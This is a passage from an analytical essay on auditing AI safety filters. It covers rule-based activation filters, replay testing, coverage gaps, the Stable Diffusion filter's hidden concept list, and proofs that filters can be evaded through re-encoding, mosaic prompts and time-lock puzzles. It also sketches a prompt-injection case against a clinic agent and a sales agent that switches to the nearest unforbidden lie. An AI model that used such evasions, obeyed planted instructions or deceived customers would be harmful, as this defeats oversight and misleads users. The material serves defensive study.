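Suppose the theatre's supplier adds an element for impersonating an organisation, so that the phishing rule stops blocking newsletters. The new example texts would teach the detector that impersonation is not "Build Trust", although bank impersonators usually try to build trust. The romance rule could then become weaker, because it relies partly on "Build Trust". The effect may be small, since the detector learned to recognise overlapping elements despite this kind of training, but the supplier would have to retest all nine rules to find out.

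*Language Model Security Modules* describes a filter that gives rule writers many more concepts to choose from. It can use a transcoder or a sparse autoencoder, which are tools that express a model's activations as a combination of features. Many of these features each respond to a single concept. The transcoder has 163,840 features, and the researchers' six rules use only 15 of them. Because the features already existed, the researchers could write rules without training a new detector, but they still had to search for suitable features and set thresholds using harmful and harmless prompts. If no existing feature fits, an operator has to train a probe.

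A feature that responds to one concept may still not match the name of the rule that uses it. The researchers measured how often each of eight rules fired alone on harmful prompts from the standard test set HarmBench and on 250 harmless prompts from another set, XSTest. They used the transcoder with the model Qwen3-4B and the sparse autoencoder with Gemma-3-4B.

| Rule | Prompts in its own category | Other category where it fired most | Harmless prompts |
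|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder: chemical and biological | 58% | Cybercrime, 5% | 3% |
| Transcoder: cybercrime | 89% | Illegal activity, 27% | 2% |
| Transcoder: illegal activity | 52% | Cybercrime, 36% | 3% |
| Transcoder: misinformation | 61% | Other harm, 19% | 1% |
| Autoencoder: chemical and biological | 52% | Illegal activity, 3% | 1% |
| Autoencoder: cybercrime | 90% | Illegal activity, 47% | 9% |
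| Autoencoder: illegal activity | 33% | Chemical and biological, 37% | 4% |
| Autoencoder: misinformation | 71% | Harassment and other harm, 17% each | 9% |

Seven of the eight rules fired most often on the category they are named after. The exception, the autoencoder's illegal activity rule, fired slightly more often on chemical and biological prompts. The same model's cybercrime rule caught more illegal activity (47%) than the illegal activity rule did (33%). Some overlap is natural because cybercrime is illegal, but an operator who switched off the cybercrime rule would lose more protection against other crimes than its name suggests.

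The filter also has rules against requests for the text of books and songs. With these rules, it refused 94% to 97% of such requests in a test. But without them, only 1.4% of Qwen's answers and 4.1% of Gemma's reproduced the protected text, according to a copyright classifier. The rules' names predict which requests the filter refuses, but most of those refusals didn't prevent any copying.

### Predicting the effect of an edit from one run

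*Language Model Security Modules* replays rules from a single run with enforcement off, using the highest value recorded for each relevant feature during each answer. A rule fires if enough of its features have reached their thresholds at any point in the answer, so these maxima show which rules would have fired. With six rules, 64 possible combinations can be examined from one run.

The replay matched the deployed filter's rates to within one percentage point and gave the same result as the filter on all 2,556 requests that the researchers checked for each model. This is good evidence that editing the rule set has predictable effects in this design.

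Replay also shows how much each rule reduces harmful answers and how much it increases refusals of harmless prompts. Without the filter, Qwen gave harmful answers to 46.5% of the cybercrime prompts. The transcoder's cybercrime rule alone cut this to 1.0%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 0.8% to 2.7%. The autoencoder's chemical and biological rule was much weaker, reducing harmful answers in its category from 46.3% to 25.9%. The transcoder's rule on books added seven percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless prompts, so a service that doesn't particularly need it could leave it off.

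The filter worked better overall when the researchers replaced these features with probes trained to detect 15 kinds of harm. One version reduced harmful answers across HarmBench from 39.4% to 3.3% and raised refusals on the harmless prompts from 0.8% to 3.1%. The rule again specifies which score must pass which threshold, but what the score means depends on what the probe learned.

The method works because the recorded maxima can only rise and the filter holds back the whole answer until it is complete. GAVEL's nine published rules are similar when the window covers the whole conversation. None of them uses NOT, so once a rule is met, it stays met. A rule such as "A AND NOT B" would be harder to replay. If A appeared before B, the rule would fire as soon as A appeared, but a record of the completed answer would contain both and suggest that the rule never fired. The operator would need to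 record when each element appeared.

Replay also can't test a rule that uses a feature nobody recorded. The researchers studied single requests, whereas in a conversation a refusal changes what the user writes next. This kind of replay doesn't work for written policies, because deleting one sentence may change how a model interprets the others. The operator has to run the model again on every test case.

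### The same rules with different results

Software around the rules can also change what a filter does. A busy server processes many users' requests in a batch, and a request's position in the batch may change as others finish. The filter in *Language Model Security Modules* stores its findings under each request's identifier. As a test, the researchers stored them by position instead and stopped clearing them when a new request arrived.

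When a filter was altered so that it judged requests on findings from other requests, 904 of its 1,704 decisions changed, although its rules and detectors stayed the same. The altered filter released answers to 878 harmful prompts that the correct version had refused. Reading the rules or testing the detectors separately would not have revealed the fault. A second version of the filter, which checks whether the required observations took place for each request, detected the missing ones and refused the affected requests.

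What a filter does also depends on when it applies its rules. This second version checks them once, after 64 tokens, so it doesn't check shorter answers or any tokens that come after the check. The operator has to decide whether to release or refuse the shorter answers, and the policy should include that decision as well as the rules. Another version checks after every token and typically stops an answer after 14 tokens, but in the main tests it refused more harmless prompts (5.2% against 3.1%) and let through more harmful answers on HarmBench (5.5% against 3.3%).

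A filter that works correctly can still give different decisions on the same prompt. The researchers submitted each prompt twice, and under normal server settings the two copies received different decisions in 0.8% to 6.3% of pairs. Other requests in the same batch can slightly alter the server's arithmetic, which can change the model's answer or move a borderline score across its threshold. A setting that removes these differences gave identical decisions in all 5,964 pairs, but it ran more slowly. So if an auditor can't reproduce a refusal, the rules may not be at fault.

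### Conflicts between rules

*Language Model Security Modules* describes a filter whose rules can only refuse or stop an answer. This avoids most conflicts between rules, because no rule can grant permission or cancel another. Adding a rule can therefore only make the filter stricter. If several rules apply at once, an order set by the operator determines which one takes effect and appears in the log.

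This makes additions predictable, but it rules out exceptions as separate rules. The theatre couldn't add "allow messages that advertise our own events" and would have to narrow the phishing rule instead. The log can also mislead someone who counts refusals by rule. If the cybercrime rule comes first and is logged as the reason for 100 refusals, removing it may release fewer than 100 answers, because the rule on illegal activity may block some of them. Replaying the run without the cybercrime rule would give the number released.

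Written policies allow exceptions, but a model has to work out how those exceptions interact. In SafePyramid's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b rarely managed this. An operator choosing a design has to weigh the convenience of exceptions against the difficulty of predicting their effects.

Conflicts become harder to handle if rules can change an answer as well as block it. GAVEL's design lets a rule steer the model by altering its activations. *Language Model Security Modules* points out that steering could hide the evidence that another rule needs. For example, one rule might push the model towards a friendlier tone and weaken the signal for "Threaten", which the tax rule requires. The paper suggests that a policy with steering rules should specify which activations each rule reads, such as those from before the steering. Replay from a run without steering would also become unreliable, since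 the model would have written a different answer with steering.

### Regression tests and upkeep

Software developers use regression tests to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. A filter's operator can do the same with a fixed set of cases and their correct decisions. After an edit, the operator counts how many of the cases that should have changed did so, and how many others changed by mistake. For the theatre, the cases that should change would be newsletters, and the others would include real phishing messages, romance scams and ordinary conversations.

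The operator should also run the old version twice to see how many decisions change without any edit. At the rates of disagreement found for duplicate prompts, between 8 and 63 of 1,000 cases could differ by chance. Without this comparison, the operator might attribute changes to a new rule that didn't cause them, or dismiss real damage as noise.

The tests are worth repeating after an edit to the rules, a change to the server, or a new version of the protected model or of the model that reads a written policy, because any of these can change the filter's decisions. Useful records therefore include more than the rule text. For each refusal, the filter in *Language Model Security Modules* stores the rule, the score, the threshold, the token at which it acted and the version of the policy.

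The number of test cases limits what a clean result can establish. Suppose an edit causes new false alarms in 1% of harmless conversations. The chance that 300 randomly chosen harmless conversations would reveal none of them is

*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%*

If 300 harmless test conversations produce no new false alarms, the operator can be fairly confident that the true rate of new false alarms is below 1%. But a service with a million harmless conversations a day could still be blocking several thousand more of them than before. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 harmless conversations with no new false alarms, and they should come from its own traffic.

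## Whether reading the rules shows which harms are missing

An operator who writes test cases from a filter's own rules will never learn about a harm that the rules leave out. Reading the rules has the same limit, because a reader can find an omission only by comparing them with another list of harms, on paper or in their head. The bank in the earlier example knew that its phishing filter covered one harm in ten because it had already written down all ten.

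Call the harms that the rules cover R, the harms on the auditor's own list T, and all the harms that matter H. Then

*Omissions the auditor finds = harms in T but not in R*

*Omissions the auditor misses = harms in H but in neither T nor R*

Nobody has a full copy of H, so the auditor can't tell how large the second group is. Improving T makes that group smaller, but reading R more carefully doesn't.

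### The Stable Diffusion filter

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, to the public in August 2022. It came with a filter that blacked out images it classified as unsafe. The developers published the filter's code but no documentation, and they didn't name the concepts it checked for. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out how the filter operated and what those concepts were.

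The filter passes each finished image to CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP tends to give an image and a phrase that describes it similar embeddings. The filter compares the image's embedding with those of 17 forbidden concepts:

*Similarity = (image · concept) ÷ (|image| × |concept|)*

Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22, and the filter blacks out the image if any score exceeds its threshold. If an image resembles one of three additional "special care" concepts, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01.

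Anyone who opened the code saw 20 lists of 768 numbers instead of 20 short phrases. Rando and colleagues recovered the phrases by guessing. They ran CLIP on the 10,000 most common English words, lists of obscene words and body parts, and the names of popular Reddit forums, then looked for embeddings that matched the stored lists. The computation took about a minute on one graphics processor.

They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found close matches for the other two. By their reading, all 17 concerned nudity or sex, and none concerned violence or gore. The three special care concepts described children.

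After they published the paper, someone pointed them to a plain-text list in a repository belonging to LAION, an organisation that builds image datasets. The list confirmed the exact matches and corrected a guess, as the concept they had taken for "naked person" was "naked child". But nothing in the repository indicated that Stable Diffusion used the list, and the list had five special care concepts while the filter had three. An auditor who found only the LAION list would have thought the filter used two concepts that it didn't.

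### What the hidden list cost

More than five weeks after the public release, the filter still had no documentation. Rando and colleagues argue that this kept application developers from assessing the risks and adding stronger checks. This seems right, since someone building a drawing app for children could have read the 17 phrases in a minute and noticed that none of them mentioned blood. The filter's developers told the researchers that they had hidden the phrases to limit users' exposure to explicit content.

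However, the researchers found the gap before they recovered the list. They already had violence in mind and tested for it with a single prompt, asking the model for a picture of a person being killed. The filter let the picture through, and the list later explained why. Someone who thought of unsafe images only as nude ones could have read all 17 phrases and considered the list complete.

The phrases could even have misled a reader who was worried about violence. They include "18+", "nsfw", "uncensored" and "explicit content", all of which people also use for gore, so the reader could reasonably have assumed that they covered a picture of a killing. The special care concepts could mislead in a similar way, because they look like extra protection for children but only make the filter stricter about the 17 sexual concepts. Violent images of children therefore got through as well. An auditor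 would have needed the phrases, the code and a test to understand this.

The list also doesn't show what the filter blocks by accident. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced his name with "Joe Biden" or "a man".

### Why lists fall short of what their writers want

A standard example of this difficulty in legal philosophy is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park, which H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued about in 1958. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a "penumbra" of uncertain ones, as Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. A car is in the core, but a tricycle is in the penumbra, according to the summary in Harvard's *Lon Fuller*, and a judge has to consider the rule's purpose to decide whether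 it is forbidden.

Hart called this feature of rules "open texture" in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*. Law has to refer to general classes of people, acts and things, and it works only if people can recognise particular cases as belonging to those classes. According to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, Hart considered open texture an advantage because it lets people interpret a rule reasonably in situations its authors did not foresee.

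That advantage depends on having someone to interpret the rule. A park keeper who sees an electric scooter for the first time can consider what the rule is for, but a keyword filter only matches the wording on its list and lets everything else through. Making a rule exact therefore also removes the means of extending it to new cases. A language model that applies a written policy can extend a rule in this way, but a reader of the policy then can't be sure which new cases the model will include. It was similarly unclear what the phrase "18+" on the Stable Diffusion list covered, and CLIP's embeddings determined this without anyone considering the phrase's purpose.

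Fuller thought that even the core depends on purpose. His example was a military truck that local people want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule's writers hardly meant to exclude it. Schauer takes Fuller to be claiming that a rule's language can never determine an outcome by itself. That is too strong for keyword filters, because the characters alone determine what they block. Fuller's point still applies when an auditor wants to know whether the writers intended that outcome.

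*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour, before anyone acts. A court decides the content of a standard, such as a ban on driving dangerously fast, when it later judges what somebody did. Rules usually cost more to write but less to interpret and apply.

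A filter that blocks twenty phishing phrases applies a rule in Kaplow's sense. One that blocks "anything that would help someone defraud a customer" applies a standard, and it could stop a fraud that nobody has invented yet. Because the standard's wording covers every kind of customer fraud, an auditor can look for omissions only by checking the filter's decisions for frauds the model failed to detect.

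Kaplow also distinguishes this question of timing from that of detail. A list of ten thousand phrases is more detailed than a list of twenty, but people decide the content of both in advance. Adding phrases fixes the omissions someone has noticed but not the others. People draft a rule once, while a filter has to interpret a standard for every message, so explicit rules make most sense for harms that recur often in a similar form.

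### Blocking what is listed or allowing only what is listed

GAVEL's rules and most written policies work like a blocklist, which permits everything it doesn't mention. An allowlist refuses everything it doesn't mention. Forgetting an entry on an allowlist usually leads to a refused request and a complaint, but a forgotten entry on a blocklist may go unnoticed until someone is harmed.

A clinic's booking agent might need four tools: `find_slots`, `book_appointment`, `cancel_appointment` and `send_reminder`. The clinic could block the dangerous tools it knows about, such as `delete_record`, or allow only the four the agent needs. Then a software update adds `export_records`. A patient's message contains a planted instruction to export every file, and the agent tries to do so. The blocklist lets the call through because nobody has added the new tool to it. The allowlist refuses the call, although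 nobody at the clinic foresaw this theft or knew about the new tool.

The allowlist blocks unforeseen tools, but not unforeseen uses of the permitted ones. An agent could still cancel four hundred appointments in one night, or put a diagnosis in a reminder and send it to the wrong number. The clinic could permit one cancellation per conversation and restrict reminders to a fixed text and the number on file. With so few tools and arguments, a person can consider what each one might do.

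Open conversation has no such short list. Suppose a general chatbot receives a million questions a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and its owner writes an allowlist of topics that covers 95% of the harmless questions. The filter would refuse about 50,000 harmless questions a day. Even if it also refused all 1,000 harmful ones, only about 2% of its refusals would be correct. In practice it would miss some harmful questions, because a question about making a poison can fall under an approved topic such as chemistry.

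China's current standard for public AI services takes the blocklist approach to conversation. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since November 2025, requires a service to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal or "unhealthy" information, and to answer all others. The standard also calls for at least 500 test questions that a service should not refuse, including questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Without these, a provider could meet the refusal requirement by refusing anything that sounds political.

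### How uneven coverage is

An auditor can build an independent list of harms from other organisations' rules. For *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 policy documents from companies, regulators and professional bodies. They used GPT-4o to help extract over 400 categories of risk and over 1,000 rules. They then used language models to generate more than 100,000 examples, with harmless counterparts on the same topics, and tested 19 filters on them.

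Among the categories taken from Instagram's policies, the filters had an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Those policies are public, so a filter's builder could have found either category by reading them. Builders may have considered false identities and their filters still scored low, because an impostor's message, like a convincing fake review, may contain nothing that shows it is fake.

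Differences between whole subjects are easier to interpret. The next table gives F1 scores for four of the filters.

| Subject | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 4 | Granite Guardian (3B) | Azure Content Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging platforms | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| EU AI Act | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| EU data protection law | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| Finance | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
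| Education | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.03 |

Kang and colleagues conclude from the Instagram categories that newer versions of a filter cover more kinds of risk. In those categories, the average F1 of Meta's Llama Guard rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, and its F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. Meta also owns Instagram, so these are the categories its filter is most likely to match. Across all the subjects tested, Llama Guard 4 did better than Llama Guard 2 only on the three kinds of social media. It did worse on the other nine sets, and its scores on the two European laws fell almost to zero. An operator who upgraded, assuming the newer version covered everything the old one did, would have lost protection without seeing any rule disappear.

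Similar scores on every subject aren't evidence of good coverage either. The smallest Llama Guard 3 scored between 0.46 and 0.52 on all twelve sets. Half of the test cases were harmful, so a filter that flagged cases by tossing a coin would score about 0.5 on every set.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that most of Poly-Guard's policies come from Western institutions and global platforms, so the benchmark lacks risks specific to other regions. A filter could do well on all 400 categories and still miss caste-based abuse, for example.

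### Asking the people who meet the harm

For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a list of possible failures by reading earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Most of the interviewees had been targets of online hate themselves. Several said that moderation systems punish people who quote an insult to condemn it, so the researchers added tests for this.

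HateCheck has 29 such tests, with 3,728 short cases in all. Eighteen contain forms of hate such as threats and hostile questions. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die." The researchers insert the names of seven groups into the same sentences, which separates the effect of the group from that of the wording.

The tests exposed gaps that no written definition would have shown. One classifier was right on 35% of the cases about women, but on between 69% and 74% of the same cases about each of the other six groups. Its written policy could have listed women with the other six groups, and a reader would not have seen the gap. Google's Perspective recognised 90% of the hateful cases but wrongly flagged 96% of the harmless negated sentences. These models date from 2020 and 2021, so the figures are weak evidence about today's filters,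 but the method still works on any filter that accepts text.

The researchers warn that passing a test shows only the absence of one particular weakness. Their selection also left out some harms. Of 59 candidate tests, they kept only those with clear right answers in single English texts. This excluded hate that depends on earlier messages, and hateful jokes, because people disagree about which jokes are hateful. One interviewee described abuse aimed at her as both Black and a woman, but each test names only one group. Test suites can easily omit such cases because it is much harder to write answers that people agree on.

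Auditors also can't simply translate the list. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages with 27 tests each, or 25 for Mandarin. It drops the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. The spelling tests also needed adapting for Arabic and Mandarin.

### What ten thousand keywords show

Under a standard from the Standardization Administration of China, a provider's keyword library should contain at least 10,000 keywords and be updated at least once a week. It should cover at least 17 of the 31 risks the standard identifies. Eight of those 17, such as inciting separatism and promoting violence or pornography, need at least 200 keywords each. The other nine are forms of discrimination and need at least 100 each.

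These figures are in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text requires checking users' input with keywords, classifiers and other means, but does not specify how many keywords. An earlier version of the requirements, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had a section on the keyword library in its main text.

The minimums for individual risks add up to

*8 × 200 + 9 × 100 = 2,500*

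so a provider could put the remaining 7,500 keywords anywhere, including all under one risk. A count also treats every keyword as equally useful. A hundred insults for women would satisfy the minimum for gender discrimination, and so might ten insults in ten spellings. Neither list would catch "We'd rather not interview anyone with small children." An inspector who counts entries learns that the provider has done some work on each of the 17 risks, but not what share of the harmful messages the keywords catch.

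The 14 risks without a keyword minimum include defamation, breaches of privacy and misuse of trade secrets. Leaving them out is sensible, since a stranger's home address contains no forbidden word. For these risks the standard relies on classifiers, which should cover all 31 risks, and on a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks that have a keyword minimum and 20 for each of the others. A provider could run its keywords on similar questions and report the share they catch for each risk, which would be far more informative than the number of keywords.

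All of these measures still depend on the same list of 31 risks. If the list omits a harm, the keywords, classifiers and test questions may all miss it. Entries such as "other types of discriminatory content" are meant to prevent this. In Kaplow's terms, they are standards within a list of rules. They make the list formally complete, but a provider who has to find 100 keywords for "other" discrimination must first decide what that includes.

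A study of one keyword list shows that its entries reveal little about its effects. C4 is a large collection of web text for training language models. Its builders removed every document that contained a word from a public blocklist, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined 100,000 of the removed documents and found that only 31% belonged to groups with largely sexual content. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

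The researchers also used a statistical model to estimate each document's dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The dialect labels are approximate, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The blocklist was also especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation, including some about same-sex marriage. Anyone could read the blocklist, but the researchers had to examine the removed documents to learn whose writing it excluded.

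### Comparing lists line by line

Supporters of explicit rules can reply that an auditor can at least compare readable rules with a list of harms and mark each harm that has no matching rule. With a trained classifier whose specification is secret, the auditor would have to find the same gaps by testing. The next table compares GAVEL's nine rules with harms involving abuse and discrimination.

| Ground | Standardization Administration of China | GAVEL | Röttger and colleagues |
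|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | Listed | Racist content | Black people |
| Nationality | Listed | Perhaps under racist content | Immigrants |
| Religion or belief | Listed | No rule | Muslims |
| Gender | Listed | No rule | Women |
| Health or disability | Listed | No rule | Disabled people |
| Age | Listed | No rule | In the definition, but no test |
| Region of origin | Listed | No rule | No test |
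| Occupation | Listed | No rule | Labelled not hateful |
| Sexual orientation | Only as "other" | Anti-LGBTQ content | Gay people |
| Gender identity | Only as "other" | Anti-LGBTQ content | Trans people |

The comparison takes a few minutes and reveals omissions. For instance, GAVEL has no rule against abuse of women or disabled people. Its builders never claimed that nine rules were enough, but an operator who installed them would want to know about these gaps. The reply is therefore sound, though limited, and being able to check for gaps this way is a practical advantage of explicit rules.

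The table also shows gaps in the lists used for comparison. The Chinese standard doesn't name sexual orientation, so an auditor who used it alone would not have noticed if GAVEL's anti-LGBTQ rule were missing. The lists also conflict, since the standard counts discrimination by occupation as a risk, while HateCheck treats "Artists are parasites to our society" as a sentence that a hate-speech filter should allow. Someone has to choose between the two before an auditor can say whether a filter without a rule on occupation is missing a harm.

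A matching line doesn't prove that the filter catches the harm, either. GAVEL's rule on racist content also requires "Create Content", so a racist remark in an ordinary reply might not satisfy it. The words "racist content" in the table don't show this condition, so an auditor who compared only headings would record the harm as covered.

No comparison can find a harm that is absent from every list. It is possible to estimate how many such harms there are by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two teams list harms separately, and the auditor counts how many appear on both lists:

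*Estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ harms on both*

If one team names 20 harms and the other names 25, with 10 on both lists, the estimated total is 50. The teams have named 35 different harms, so about 15 are still missing. If 18 are on both lists, the estimated total falls to about 28. The teams have then named 27 different harms, which suggests that only one is missing.

The second result is reassuring only if the teams worked independently and every harm was equally easy to think of. Two teams of security engineers who read the same news would name many of the same harms and overlook many of the same ones, so the estimate would be too low. An auditor would get a more accurate estimate by pairing the engineers with people like HateCheck's interviewees.

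Operators can also look for unlisted harms in material that nobody has sorted into categories. The Chinese standard requires providers to accept complaints from the public and to employ monitoring staff, whose duties include analysing those complaints. However, complaints arrive only after something has gone wrong. Staff could instead read a random sample of conversations, but they would mostly find common harms. They would have to read about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs in 1 of 100,000.

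## Whether fixed rules hold against attackers who adapt

Even if an operator lists every harm that matters, a persistent attacker can still find a way past the rules. The rules stay the same until the operator edits them, while an attacker can learn from each refusal and try something else. Critics often treat this as the main weakness of explicit rules, though much of the evidence comes from tests of trained filters or from theorems that cover every kind of filter.

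### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, the tester collects harmful requests, runs the filter on them and counts how many it catches. In an adaptive test, people or programs attack the filter, see how it responds and adjust their next attempt. GAVEL's evasion tests were fixed because the researchers chose the three disguises in advance. Anthropic's red-teaming was adaptive because participants could spend weeks learning what the classifiers missed.

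A fixed test can make a filter look much stronger than it is. Suppose a tester tries 100 ways of disguising a request, and the filter stops 98 of them. The tester reports a failure rate of 2%. An attacker who tries the same 100 disguises will find the two that work and use only those, so nearly all of the attacker's later requests will get through. The two rates measure different things:

*Failure rate in a fixed test = average success of the methods tested*

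*Failure rate against an adaptive attacker = success of the best method the attacker finds*

An attacker can invent methods that the tester never thought of. If the test is public, the filter's builders may have trained on it, which raises the score without making new attacks harder.

The result of an adaptive test depends on the attackers' skill, budget and patience, so a filter that survives a week of attacks may have faced a weak team. Testers therefore often report how much effort a successful attack took, as well as whether anyone succeeded. Fixed tests are still better for regression testing.

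### The nearest unblocked strategy

Alignment theorists describe a similar problem with AI systems that pursue goals. Suppose a system compares possible actions and chooses the one that scores highest. Its designers see that this action is harmful and forbid it. The system then chooses the best action that remains, which may closely resemble the forbidden one and do the same harm. Theorists call this the "nearest unblocked strategy":

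*Choice = the highest-scoring action that no rule forbids*

A new rule removes an action from the choice but doesn't change how the system scores the others.

For example, a gym might tell its sales agent to maximise sign-ups. These are the agent's options, with invented figures:

| What the agent tells customers | Sign-ups per 100 customers |
|---|---|
| The discount ends today (false) | 12 |
| Only two places are left (false) | 11 |
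| Most of your neighbours have joined (false) | 10 |
| An accurate description of the gym | 6 |

The agent starts with the false deadline. If the gym forbids claims about deadlines, the agent switches to the false shortage and loses only one sign-up per 100 customers. The gym needs three rules before honesty becomes the agent's best option, and a real agent could find many more false claims. A single rule against false statements would cover all of them, but then the filter would have to judge what is true.

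The same reasoning applies to a person trying to get past a filter, whether the filter uses rules or a trained classifier. A classifier blocks a region of similar texts instead of a list, but an attacker can still look for a text just outside that region.

The argument is strongest where close substitutes are plentiful, as they are in conversation. It is weaker if the gym's agent has only one tool that can charge a customer's card, because blocking that tool stops unauthorised charges. Many human attackers are also less persistent than an optimising system and give up after a few refusals, so even an imperfect rule can stop a large share of casual misuse.

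### Meaning that survives re-encoding

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues ask whether any filter could reliably recognise forbidden meaning. They begin with computer programs, because language models can write them. Rice's theorem, a classic result in the theory of computation, concerns what programs do rather than how their code looks. It shows that if some behaviours are permitted and others are not, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is permitted. A perfect filter for malicious programs would have to do this, so it can't exist.

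The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers, but they cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice.

Their other result applies to outputs of limited length. It rests on two assumptions:

- The model can follow an instruction to re-encode its answer in a way that the user can reverse.
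- If a text is forbidden, its encoded form is forbidden too whenever the recipient can decode it.

Suppose a model can produce only four texts, and a filter permits A and B but forbids C and D. A user could have set up a code with the model in which A stands for C and B stands for D. The filter can't distinguish A used literally from A used as code for C. Under the second assumption, it must forbid A if the user may know the code, and it must forbid B for the same reason. A consistent filter must therefore permit all four texts or none. The proof extends this reasoning to all texts up to a given length.

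This proof sets a very demanding standard because it treats any text as forbidden, even a shopping list, if somebody might be able to decode it into something harmful. A real filter can act on what is likely and allow most shopping lists. The proof also allows arbitrary codes, but a user who already knew which harmless sentence stood for which forbidden one would learn little from the model. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that a real attacker would usually need a general encoding method that works without the attacker knowing the answer in advance. They also note that models make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions, although access to a tool that runs code reduces this problem.

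A filter that checks the request as well as the answer could look for an instruction to encode the answer. But if that instruction is itself a complicated program, the filter again has to determine what a program does.

Readable pattern rules avoid the theoretical problem in one sense. A program can always determine whether a text contains a given phrase, so an auditor can verify such a rule completely. But these rules ignore meaning, so they can miss encoded text that contains none of the listed phrases. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that a filter could be much safer if it allowed only pre-approved answers, but the model would then be far less useful.

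Even a filter that judged every answer correctly could fail against what Glukhov and colleagues call "mosaic prompts", where a user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combines them into something harmful. The user has to know how the pieces fit together, or get the model to explain it. The researchers conclude that developers should treat filtering as a security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

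### Models that no fast filter can protect

A filter usually has to use much less computing power than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can make harmful prompts impossible to detect. For any source of varied, innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter running significantly faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones.

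Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic method of hiding a message so that anyone can create the puzzle quickly but nobody can solve it without a long computation. The construction works roughly as follows:

1. An innocent prompt involves many arbitrary choices of wording, which a program could make with random numbers.
2. The attacker hides a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle and uses the puzzle's random-looking digits to make those choices.
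3. The model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction.
4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so the prompt looks to it like any other innocent one.

The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers consider plausible but have not proved. It also requires innocent prompts to vary enough to leave room for the hidden digits. Most importantly, it shows only that such a model exists, and Ball and colleagues had to construct one that recovers and solves hidden puzzles. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that flaws cryptographers once thought artificial have later caused real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

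They also prove versions in which the filter may run for longer than the model, within the usual limits of efficient computation, and the model cooperates with the attacker by sharing a secret key or having a public one. For output filters, they prove that a model can give harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from another model's answers. They construct the standard of harm along with the model in that proof, so the result doesn't cover cases where harm is easy to recognise from the text.

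The proofs by Glukhov et al. and Ball et al. don't depend on how a filter reaches its decision. Both cover filters that have only the text to work with, and Ball et al. also assume that the filter has too little computing power. Such a filter could be a Boolean rule, a model reading a written policy or a trained classifier, so these results give no reason to prefer a classifier to a rule.

The assumptions about access matter more for choosing a design. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from external filters that have no access to the model's internals. GAVEL and Anthropic's probe both read activations, so that conclusion doesn't cover them. A model that decodes a harmful instruction may represent its meaning internally even if the text doesn't show it, so these filters might detect the instruction. The main theorem also doesn't cover a large policy model that guards a small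 chatbot, because the policy model isn't faster than the chatbot.

Neither paper estimates how often real filters fail, and an operator can't use the theorems to tell whether a filter misses one attack in a million or half of them.

### Ten trained filters on unfamiliar prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available filter models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. The new prompts mostly presented harmful requests as ordinary professional ones, such as research or business enquiries. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate filter overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

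Part of this gap comes from the mix of prompts. By the paper's totals, about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a filter that never blocked anything would have scored 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set. The paper also gives each filter's accuracy on all harmful and all harmless prompts. The last two columns show estimates, based on these figures, of how many harmful prompts each filter caught in each set. The estimates are ranges because the paper doesn't report how each filter handled the 10 harmless new prompts.

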